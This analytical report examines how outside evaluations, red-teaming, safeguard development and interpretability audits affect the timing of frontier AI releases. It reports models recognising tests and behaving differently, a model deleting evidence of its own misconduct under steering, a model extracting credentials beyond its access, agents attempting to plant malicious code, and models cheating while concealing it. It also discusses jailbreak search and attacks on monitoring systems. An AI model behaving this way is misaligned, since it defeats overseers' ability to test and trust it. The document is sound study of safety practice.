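The table's entries can't be read as delays, because a lab may choose its launch date first and give evaluators whatever days are left. Anthropic said the UK institute and Apollo tested Sonnet 4.5 on "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround", which sounds like testing scheduled to fit a launch date.

METR finished testing o1-preview three days before OpenAI released it. It sent its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release, and those on Codex-Max five days before. The UK institute tested Opus 4.5 for eight days, finishing about four days before launch. These gaps don't show whether the developers set the launch dates before or after they had the results.

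Tests left unfinished at release are better evidence of whether outside evaluation delays deployment. The UK AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, and OpenAI changed them. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute couldn't properly test whether the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI did have results from other outside attackers to rely on. If the release had required the institute's confirmation, OpenAI would have had to delay it.

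Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 without waiting for outside review of its report on the model's risk of sabotage. The report came after the launch, and METR (2026) published its review on March 12, five weeks after the model's release.

### The assessment that Apollo didn't give

When an outside evaluation doesn't fit the available time, a lab can release the model without it, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Apollo a first checkpoint on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and a second on January 26. That left at most eight full working days before the release on February 5, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that. Apollo expected that the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card.

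Apollo could presumably have rerun the tests it had used on earlier models, but the results might have meant little, because a model may behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo had already raised this concern about Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. METR likewise thinks a model such as Codex-Max could easily tell when it was taking one of METR's tests. An evaluator that can't trust its existing tests has to develop new ones, and it may not know what they should look like until it has seen the model.

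Apollo's evaluation added no delay to Opus 4.6, but it produced no formal finding about whether the model was likely to deceive people. Apollo was right not to issue a hurried report, which readers could easily have mistaken for reassurance. Because an outside group can have access to a model without producing a formal finding, a list of the groups with access is a poor measure of how well they tested it.

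### Twenty business days

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes a much longer window, at least 20 business days, as appropriate for most systemic risks and methods of evaluation. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, describes 20 business days as often necessary for "substantially novel systems". Charnock and colleagues treat the Code's figure as a requirement, but the Code's wording allows exceptions. The Code also lets signatories go without an outside evaluator if they have shown that a model is as safe as an earlier one, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

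Meeting the standard of 20 business days would add three calendar weeks to a one-week testing window. If the one-week test was the last step before release and access couldn't start earlier, the longer test would delay release by 21 days. If the one-week test finished 10 days before everything else was ready, the delay would be 11 days. If access started three weeks earlier, there would be no added delay.

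The UK institute began testing Opus 4.5 on November 13, 2025. A test period of 20 business days would have ended on December 10, which was 16 days after the model's release. For Opus 4.6, 20 business days from the first Monday on which Apollo had a checkpoint would have ended on February 20, or 15 days after release. Neither calculation includes time for the lab to respond to the findings.

The three extra weeks need not make releases less frequent, as long as the evaluator can test successive models at the same time. If a new model arrived every 21 days and each took 28 days to test, the tests of one model would overlap with those of the next by a week. The evaluator would therefore need enough people and computing power to test an average of one and a third models at a time. Fewer models would need the full period if labs reserved it for substantially new ones, as the wording of AEF-1 implies.

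### Arguments for and against longer access

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems. They can use existing tests and standard methods of attack, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. More time makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability or to overestimate the danger, and developers have their own reasons to want to avoid overestimates.

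The dates for Codex-Max support this argument. If METR had stopped a week after receiving its first checkpoint, it would have finished on November 11, the day before OpenAI reported the bug. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, also said greater access and better methods made the evaluation of GPT-5 more meaningful than those of earlier models. But Barnes was talking about access in general, so the extra time may have mattered less than the information OpenAI provided.

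In its 2024 plan, the UK institute described three levels of testing, with worrying or surprising results at one level leading to the next. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests that involve more manual work take one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests, which can include trials with human participants, take several weeks. Under that plan, three working days with Opus 4.6 would have been enough only for automated tests. Better tools may have sped up the work since then, but some of the time saved has probably gone into dealing with models that cheat or recognize tests.

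The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, warns in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that fully repeating a lab's tests takes substantial time and computing power, and that few outside organizations can do rigorous and secure work. It suggests that checking selected results may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. Charnock and colleagues, who favor more access, concede that a longer evaluation takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay release. The model could also change so much during the 20 days that the evaluators' results no longer describe the released version.

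Outside testing also raises security concerns. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier that year. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but the theft of a key to an unreleased model could be far more serious. Outside tests can also go wrong. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes cyber tests in which the UK institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them involving Claude Mythos 5. In one, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled Anthropic's cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls.

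The developers have a strong case against giving every model the same long testing window, but a weaker case that outside testing delays release, because the lab decides when access begins. Evaluators could run their slow tests on an earlier version of the model, as labs do with their own, and run only the automated tests on the release candidate. The UK institute was considering something like this in 2024, with most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model, though it said that how similar the two models need to be was an open scientific problem. This approach would still take staff time and require tight security for an unfinished model, but it would avoid most of the delay.

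### Evaluators inside the labs

A more ambitious way to start early is to give evaluators ongoing access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

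OpenAI followed with agreements covering METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, but delaying publication doesn't delay the model. These terms are looser than those OpenAI described a year earlier, which required its written approval for any publication based on an unreleased model.

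Embedded evaluators can save time because they already have accounts, security clearance and working relationships when a new checkpoint appears. They may also see it weeks before it becomes a release candidate, which would let the lab fix any serious problem they find while other work continues. Some tests would still have to wait for the final version, but evaluators could do the setup and much of the elicitation earlier.

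METR also wants this access because evaluators can't answer some questions by testing a finished model. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehavior, and METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed. If a later model showed fewer signs of misbehavior, it might have become better behaved or better at avoiding detection. METR says a traditional test before release can't distinguish between the two, because that requires deep access to the lab's internal systems.

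Such work can proceed separately from any launch, as it did in earlier exercises. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, and METR reported the results in March 2026. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organization, each sent one person to do the same at OpenAI, and METR published that report in October. METR also reviews Anthropic's periodic risk reports. Its review of one section of the February report appeared in May, and its reviews of two sections of the August report appeared in October and November. These reviews follow the company's reporting schedule, which does not depend on launches. If a release had to wait for such a review, it could be delayed by two or three months.

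METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes more of this work. METR would study a developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. This could catch dangers that arise long before a public launch, but it couldn't replace tests of whether a particular model helps people make weapons. The arrangements are too new for there to be evidence of how they affect release dates. The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect because they represent a regulator that can order changes, whereas METR can only report what it finds.

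### Testing by governments

Government evaluators can use secret information about national security threats, which gives them a clear advantage over private ones. Otherwise, the two groups do similar work before release and get similar amounts of time for it. CAISI had a week with Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of attacks on the model, and a week with Opus 4.6.

Labs give the UK institute and CAISI access voluntarily, and the law doesn't require them to wait for either before releasing a model. Transformer pointed out in April 2026 that companies had no obligation to act on what government evaluators told them. In September, according to Ticong, Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had allowed tests of Mythos 5. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic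 had held back a second model, and that OpenAI would not give the institute access to a new model either.

Anthropic probably withheld the model from the UK institute because of pressure from the Trump administration, not a shortage of time. The administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, and it dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Withholding the model may have saved Anthropic some days, but only if the institute's tests would have finished after all the other work needed for release.

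On August 3, 2026, the White House said it had completed its own framework for testing advanced American models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as voluntary and concerned with hacking ability. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the administration did not disclose the text, the measures it would use or when companies would start. The framework was still secret in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how long the tests take or whether participating companies have agreed to wait for the results.

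A voluntary review can still affect who gets a model. Ticong reports that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organizations after a US government review. A lab that depends on good relations with the government may treat such a review as mandatory before release, even though no law requires it. Outsiders would find it hard to see any resulting delay.

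## Red-teaming and the building of safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's work on GPT-5.5's safeguards was an example of red-teaming, the deliberate search for ways to make a model or its safeguards fail. Red-teaming rarely has to delay a release, because it can start months earlier and continue afterward. Labs can't repair a weakness and test the repair until someone has found the weakness, so this work tends to fall late in the schedule. In 2026, Anthropic twice held back the general release of powerful models because its safeguards against misuse weren't good enough.

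### Attack, repair and retest

Red-teamers start with a list of things a model shouldn't do, such as helping someone write malicious software, and try to get it to do them. When an attack works, they check whether the same method works on many other requests. Engineers then choose a repair, and the quickest is usually to adjust a filter. Retraining a classifier on examples of the attack takes longer. The slowest repair is to return the model to post-training, which produces a new checkpoint, so some earlier test results may no longer hold. The testers then repeat the attack, check that ordinary requests still work, and look for new attacks, because a repair may block one version of an attack and miss close variants.

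The length of this loop depends heavily on how often the testers succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a round of attacks takes 5 days and a repair takes 4, and that the lab stops after the first round that finds nothing serious. If each round has a probability *p* of finding something serious, the lab can expect 1/(1 − *p*) rounds of attacks and *p*/(1 − *p*) repairs:

expected length = (5 + 4*p*) / (1 − *p*) days

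At the same pace of work, the loop takes an average of 14 days when *p* is 50% and 41 days when *p* is 80%. In practice, *p* should fall as the lab fixes the obvious weaknesses, but a rushed fix can create a new one.

Red-teaming can't prove that no flaws remain, so the lab needs some other reason to stop. A time limit makes the release date predictable, but another week of testing might have revealed a serious flaw. A target, such as a maximum success rate for a fixed set of attacks, gives the engineers a clear goal but makes the finishing date uncertain. Meeting the target also provides little evidence about attacks outside the set. In many cases, the lab probably relies on judgment to decide when to stop.

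Anthropic appears to have relied on judgment to decide when Claude Fable 5's safeguards were ready for release. Its staff red-teamed the misuse classifiers extensively, and then outsiders attacked them in a bug bounty, which pays people for the weaknesses they find. SecurityWeek reports that testers spent more than 1,000 hours on the bounty and found no universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on a wide range of requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Anthropic concluded the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

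The 1,000 hours are good evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but they don't show that there were none. If testers of that skill found one every 330 hours on average, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. Attackers could together spend far more than 330 hours in the first days after a public release. Ruling out rarer jailbreaks with the same confidence takes proportionally more testing, about 3,000 hours without a success for a rate of one per 1,000 hours.

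How long testing delays a release depends on the number of testers as well as the total hours. Twenty-five people working 40-hour weeks could do 1,000 hours of testing in one week, while five people would need five weeks. A lab can shorten the search for flaws by hiring more testers, but repairs are harder to speed up this way because each round of testing and repair depends on the results of the last.

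### Searching while other work continues

OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. For GPT-4o, outside red-teaming ran from early March to late June 2024, according to the system card excerpts that miclchen collected. OpenAI launched the model on May 13, about ten weeks after the red-teaming began and about six weeks before it ended.

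The May launch clearly didn't depend on finishing the red-teaming. It may have depended on the results up to that point. Some of the later work may have been on features that weren't yet public, since OpenAI launched text and images first and the new voice mode later. Either way, red-teaming that lasted more than three months can't have delayed the first release by nearly that long.

Red-teamers tested several snapshots of GPT-4o, at different stages of training and with safeguards in different states of completion. OpenAI used a similar approach for GPT-5 in 2025, when Microsoft's AI Red Team, with more than 70 experts, attacked several checkpoints over several weeks. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so this was not an independent evaluation, but independence matters less when the purpose is to find weaknesses that the developer can fix.

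Attacking a series of checkpoints lets the lab repair the model between them and see whether each repair survives later training, but the final checkpoint may get the least attention. If the lab finishes a safeguard in the last week of red-teaming, testers have at most a week to attack its final form, however long they spent on earlier versions.

Automated attacks help with this problem because a lab can quickly repeat them on each new version. The lab can also use the attacks to build safeguards. According to SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public*, Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers partly on attacks from its automated red-teamers, so some of the red-teaming had to happen before the classifiers were finished.

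### What a lab can build before the model exists

A lab usually protects a model with several safeguards at once. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, and misuse classifiers add a separate screen. Account checks restrict some abilities to customers whose identity or purpose the lab has verified, and monitoring looks for patterns of misuse across many conversations. Much of this carries over from one model to the next.

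| Safeguard | What the lab can prepare or reuse | What needs the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Example requests and suitable answers | The training and the tests of whether refusals hold |
| Classifier that reads text | Definitions of misuse, training examples, often the classifier itself | Setting how strict it is, and attacks on the model and classifier together |
| Screen that reads the model's internal activity | Training examples | Fitting the screen to the new model |
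| Account checks | Identity checks and rules for access | Deciding which abilities to restrict |
| Monitoring | Software, staff and procedures for suspending accounts | Adding kinds of misuse that only the new model makes possible |

Fable 5's cyber safeguards include both kinds of classifier. The first stage screens the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. According to SC Media, a second stage uses a separate classifier. An activation screen can use information that doesn't appear in the answer, but two networks generally represent the same idea with different numbers, so the lab has to refit the screen to each new model, or at least check that it still works. A classifier that reads only text is easier to reuse, although a more capable model may produce dangerous answers unlike any in the classifier's training data.

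Anthropic also used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as the fallback when the classifiers trigger. As a result, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's cyber tests, while the same weights without the classifiers scored far higher. Using Opus 4.8 as the fallback reduced new safety work, because Anthropic had already assessed the risks of releasing that model to the public.

Making the classifiers strict was also quicker than making them precise. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model. Making a classifier stricter can be as simple as changing a threshold. Teaching it to tell an attacker from a security engineer with a similar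 question takes more examples, more training and another round of attacks. Anthropic said that less than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards. The earlier release had a drawback for those users, whose requests went to the weaker model.

### How long the public waited for Fable 5

General release still had to wait for the new safeguards. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to partners in April 2026, it said it hoped to offer the same level of ability to all users if it could develop safeguards that reliably prevent misuse. Labs seldom state so clearly that release depends on safeguards.

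Amodei later said, in reply to a critic, that the company first had Mythos-class models in February and didn't make them generally available until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were in place (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). The article's headline calls this a four-month hold. An early version of Mythos Preview went into internal use on February 24, and Fable 5 came out 15 weeks later, on June 9.

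The safeguards probably delayed public access by less than 15 weeks, because Anthropic needed some of that time for other tests and for the system card, which it published on April 7. If it could otherwise have opened Mythos Preview to everyone that day, the safeguards delayed public access to this level of ability by nine weeks. The delay would be shorter if the company also lacked enough servers for a general release.

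Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, which is newer than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic did not hold one finished model back for the whole nine weeks while it built filters. It could develop the classifiers against Mythos Preview while the next model was still in training. Mythos Preview was a reasonable stand-in because Mythos 5 scored only modestly higher on cyber tests.

Amodei said that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting. In October, the company said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The safeguards may only have postponed the danger, since attackers would soon have another model to use. The delay was still useful if defenders repaired their software in the meantime, and about 200 organizations had access to Mythos for that purpose before the general release.

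### The pause of November 2026

By November, Anthropic's misuse classifiers were again delaying releases. In his November 30 essay, Amodei disclosed that the company had recently pushed back some launches by pausing the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers weren't yet good enough for models with greater abilities.

Amodei gave no length for the pause. The six weeks reported in some coverage is the length of the separate postponement of pre-training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement about the classifiers in full but combines the two decisions. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) has a headline about release, although the article says that Anthropic had pushed back training. The original passage,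 reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), applies the six weeks only to pre-training. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also attach the figure to training.

The start of the pause is uncertain too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and Rojas found they were still the newest models in the company's newsroom on December 1. If the pause began after that release, it had lasted at most three weeks when Amodei announced it. It could also have begun earlier and delayed the launch of Fable 5.2. Amodei's wording suggests the pause was still in force on November 30, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes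 it that way. Models that were already public stayed available.

The announcement is still stronger evidence of delay than most published testing dates. Amodei said the classifiers had delayed launches, so the classifiers were on the critical path. Outsiders can't tell whether the models were otherwise ready, how many launches were delayed, or for how long.

The pause also shows that classifiers good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged its safeguards robust enough to release Fable 5. A more capable model can do more damage when an attack succeeds, so a failure rate that was acceptable in June may be too high in November. Attackers may also have improved, though Amodei cited the demands of more capable models.

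Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Most came from the teams that build and run its models. Extra people can collect training examples, attack several safeguards at once and work on different repairs in parallel. But they can't retest a classifier until someone has retrained it, so doubling the staff probably wouldn't halve the pause. The transfers may also slow the development of later models.

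### Safeguards ready in advance

Anthropic had faced a similar problem in February 2025. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in the middle of that month, senior members of its safety team warned Amodei that without the right safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone create biological weapons. The model was days from release, and it came out before the end of the month. A warning that late leaves a lab with unattractive options: postpone the launch, rush to build safeguards, or look for evidence that the concern is mistaken.

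Anthropic was better prepared three months later, when it launched Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. For the first time, it applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections defined in its safety framework at the time. These included stronger security against theft of the weights and measures to keep the model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it hadn't established that Opus 4 needed these protections, but could no longer clearly rule it out.

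If the protections hadn't been ready, Anthropic would have had to settle that question before the launch or wait while it built them. It had begun the slow work much earlier. In January 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues published *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper on the type of classifier that Anthropic later used for Opus 4. Outsiders had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers had to build a better version. Because this happened months before Opus 4 came out, the extra work didn't have to delay a launch.

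A lab that builds safeguards early spends money and staff time on protections that a model may turn out not to need, and strict safeguards can drive customers away. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes cite this to win customers. A lab also has to predict which dangers its next model will bring and how strong the defenses must be. Anthropic's preparation worked for Opus 4, but in November 2026 the company found its existing classifiers inadequate for its newer models.

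### Models that the lab can't repair after release

A lab that runs a model on its own servers can release it with imperfect safeguards and improve them later, as Anthropic did with the precision of Fable 5's classifiers. Publishing a model's weights removes most of this option. Anyone can then run the model without the lab's classifiers, account checks or monitoring, and can weaken its refusal training by training it further. If the lab finds a serious weakness after release, it can publish a better version, but it can't recall the copies already downloaded.

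The argument for finishing red-teaming before release is therefore stronger for open-weight models. The lab also has fewer possible fixes, since a lasting safeguard has to be part of the weights. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model learns less about the subject.

The Chinese lab Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), but the previous model had scored only 33%. A model that is good at programming in general can evidently do well on hacking tests without much direct instruction in hacking.

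Filtering the data probably added little or no time at the end of the schedule, because a lab can do it while it prepares the training run. But the protection was weak, and Moonshot couldn't strengthen it as easily as a company can adjust a classifier. If tests show that the finished model still has too much ability, the lab has to retrain it, perhaps from an early stage, or accept the result.

Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot published the weights on November 4, 12 days after the release. During such an interval, a lab still controls the servers, so it has a last chance to fix or withdraw the model. Twelve days would be enough to add a filter or correct a narrow fault, but probably not to retrain the model on different data.

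## Interpretability audits

Before releasing a model, a lab can supplement tests of its answers with an interpretability audit, which examines activity inside the neural network for signs that the model is being deceptive or believes it is being tested. The case for these audits has grown stronger as models have become better at recognizing tests, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The audits take a lot of skilled work, but no lab seems to have publicly attributed a delayed release to one.

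### How an audit works

For each token (a small piece of text), every layer of a language model produces a list of internal numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these activations that correspond to ideas. They sometimes use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to represent any set of activations as a mixture of a few "features" from a very large collection. They work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) describes a feature that responded to false statements and invented terms, and made the model more likely to write words such as "fake" and "fraud".

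A simpler method compares two prompts. Researchers record the model's activations as it reads "The following is a fictional scenario", record them again with "real" in place of "fictional", and subtract one set from the other. The difference is a direction in the activations that roughly separates fictional scenarios from real ones.

A feature can be active during a test without influencing what the model does. To find out whether it matters, auditors suppress or strengthen it while the model works, which they call steering. If x is the list of activations at some layer and v is the direction for "this is a test", they replace x with

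x′ = x − s·v

where s sets the strength of the suppression. Then they repeat the behavioral tests. If misbehavior becomes more common, the belief that it was a test was probably holding some of it back. Auditors also steer along unrelated directions for comparison, because any large enough disturbance might make a model behave badly.

### Work that can start early

Research on the methods used in interpretability audits goes on for years and doesn't depend on any one model. When Anthropic audited Sonnet 4.5, for example, it borrowed a technique from the interpretability company Goodfire. The technique exaggerates the differences between two versions of a model so that rare behaviors show up more often.

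A lab has to fit other tools, including sparse autoencoders, to each new model, as it does with the activation screens in its safeguards, but it can use a snapshot from before the release candidate. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5's autoencoder on a snapshot taken during post-training and checked that the autoencoder was about as accurate on other snapshots. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also trained an early snapshot to describe activations in ordinary language. It found that this "activation oracle" still gave useful descriptions of later snapshots' activations.

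There are few figures for how much time and computing power this fitting takes. A related test on Opus 4.6 gives some idea of how a lab handles resource-intensive work. To check whether the model's written reasoning contained hidden codes, Anthropic retrained the model on 11,000 math transcripts, once with the original reasoning and once with a paraphrase. Because of the resources needed, it used a snapshot from before the final one.

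Suppose, with invented numbers, that fitting the tools takes 10 days, the audit takes 5, and product work takes another 12 days once the release candidate is ready. A lab that waits for the release candidate before fitting the tools finishes the audit on day 15, which delays release by three days. If it fits the tools during training, the audit ends on day 5 and adds no delay.

Auditors need a model close to the final one. When Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5, misbehavior rose much more in an earlier snapshot than in the final model. Auditing only that snapshot would have made the released model look worse than it was, and an early audit of another model could make its released version look better than it is.

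### Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic believes its interpretability audit of Sonnet 4.5 was the first done on a leading model before release. The researchers first compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model, without deciding in advance what to look for. Several of the features that had grown the most on tests of misbehavior were related to fake or fictional content. The model also said more often that it was being tested, so the team focused on whether this suspicion affected its behavior.

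The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent the suspicion and suppressed them one at a time. The main test had 100 scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence.

| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehavior, no steering | Misbehavior, suspicion suppressed | Misbehavior by the older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
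| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent at most | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete files that showed its own misconduct. With the suspicion suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Steering along ten randomly chosen features produced no misbehavior on the main test, so the effect wasn't due to disturbance alone. Anthropic, which had adjusted the steering strength by trial and error, acknowledged that steering might have impaired the model's reasoning somewhat. The 9% is the worst result from 14 attempts, so it is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

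The audit made Sonnet 4.5's perfect scores less reassuring, but it gave some evidence of real improvement, because even the steered model misbehaved less than Sonnet 4. Anthropic found no sign that the model was deliberately trying to fool its testers, and guessed instead that recognizing a test made ethical principles more salient to it.

Opus 4.6 gave a similar result five months later. Suppressing one direction, which contrasted a test with an ordinary conversation, moderately increased misbehavior in long automated tests. Most of the increase came from the model cooperating with misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying it. With the direction suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 normally did, but less often than Sonnet 4.5 normally did. Misbehavior stayed near zero on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

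Anthropic offered two explanations for the increase. Opus 4.6 might help with misuse more often in real use than its test scores suggested. Or suspicion might be part of how the model recognizes a misuse attempt, in which case it would be suspicious of real attackers too, and the unsteered scores would better reflect its behavior in real use. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

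In the blackmail scenario, steering almost eliminated the model's open remarks about being tested, but the activation oracle still detected signs in many transcripts that the model believed it was being tested. Steered tests may therefore still underestimate misbehavior.

### The Mythos and Fable models

By April 2026, Anthropic was using these tools during training as well as at the end. For Mythos Preview, it sampled training transcripts and flagged those with unusually high activity in features for deception, cheating and similar concepts. Another Claude model grouped and filtered the flagged transcripts, and researchers read the most worrying ones. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that this process revealed. Any time spent on these fixes was part of training, so it wouldn't appear as a delay between the release candidate and the launch.

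The audit also found that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic thought this rate was low enough that it still understood the model's behavior reasonably well. Anthropic had no comparable figure for earlier models because the method was new.

In one case of reckless behavior, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed for a task and tried to extract them from another program's memory. Features for security risks were active as it did so. Anthropic reported that interpretability work on Mythos 5 likewise indicated that the model recognized reckless actions as transgressions while taking them. These findings help with diagnosis because they suggest that teaching a model which actions are forbidden won't be enough to prevent them. But the effect of such features is hard to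 predict. In Mythos Preview, strengthening a feature for transgression made destructive actions more likely in some contexts and made the model more cautious in others.

According to the technology blog Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic found hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of Fable 5's training episodes in coding environments where cheating the grader was a high risk. This awareness mostly affected how the model presented its work, not the code. The figure can't be compared with the 29% for Mythos Preview because that came from a different set of transcripts.

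Anthropic has published unusually detailed audits, so most of the evidence about timing comes from that company. Similar work could follow at OpenAI because its embedded evaluators include Goodfire.

### Searching for a planted goal

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if the auditors would have found a problem had there been one. Researchers can check this by planting a problem, as Marks and colleagues did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed the automatic scoring systems used in training would rate highly, then asked four teams who didn't know this to investigate the model.

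The three teams that could examine the weights and training data all found the hidden goal. The fourth, which could only talk to the model as an ordinary customer would, did not. This result supports giving auditors deep access, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability in particular. The successful teams also searched the training data and probed the model's behavior, so the comparison can't show how much examining the model's internals contributed.

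The teams also had an easier job in one respect than auditors of a real model, because the experimenters had planted a hidden goal for them to find. A lab auditing its release candidate doesn't know whether one exists, so it can't tell when the search is complete and has to set a time limit, as it does with red-teaming.

Later work has sped up parts of the search. An activation oracle can describe a model's activity at thousands of points without a researcher interpreting each feature, and an automated pipeline can choose which transcripts people should read. Anthropic warned that its later version of the oracle, the activation verbalizer, sometimes invents details, so its researchers trust an idea more when the descriptions mention it repeatedly.

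### Why no release seems to have moved

One possible explanation is that audits happen during other testing. Before wide internal use of the first usable version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran about a dozen checks on it in parallel within 24 hours. One was an automated test that suppressed the model's suspicion that it was being tested. A basic steered test can evidently take a day or less once the tools are ready. A full investigation takes longer, but Anthropic did much of that work for Mythos Preview on earlier versions too.

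This explains why audits don't routinely delay releases, but not why no lab has held a model back after a worrying result. A serious enough finding could cause a long delay even if the audit began early.

The results so far may not have been bad enough to delay deployment. Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than older models even when steered. Anthropic judged the steered results mainly by this comparison, which is a weak standard if the older models had problems too. Anthropic also reported that none of the increases in misbehavior it saw in Opus 4.6 affected its assessment of whether to deploy. The audits also appear to have been advisory.

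Evidence from outside interpretability has changed Anthropic's decisions and risk estimates. The company withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of the model's hacking ability. It cited incidents in cyber tests when it raised its estimate of alignment risk for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 from "very low" to "low". Incidents are easier to act on than features found inside a model because there is less room to dispute what the model did.

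The most likely explanation is therefore that the findings were mild and the audits were advisory. An audit could still have delayed deployment by a few days without outsiders knowing.

### Whether release should depend on an audit

In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic recommended making audits of model internals a standard part of safety testing before release. The case for these audits is strongest for models that recognize most tests as tests, because internal evidence is one of the few ways to judge how well their good behavior in tests predicts their behavior after release. If audits stay optional, a lab in a hurry can skip them even for these models.

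The objection is that present methods can't support a decision to pass or fail a model. In one case, a faulty tool gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a math problem, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Deception features were active, which looked like evidence of a lie, but closer analysis traced 491 to a calculation the model had made before using the tool and found no intent to deceive. The features did become active just after the model gave the answer, which suggested that it then recognized its report as misleading. An audit that failed any model with active deception features would have blocked Opus 4.6 over this minor fault, but it might never block any model if it required proof of intent instead.

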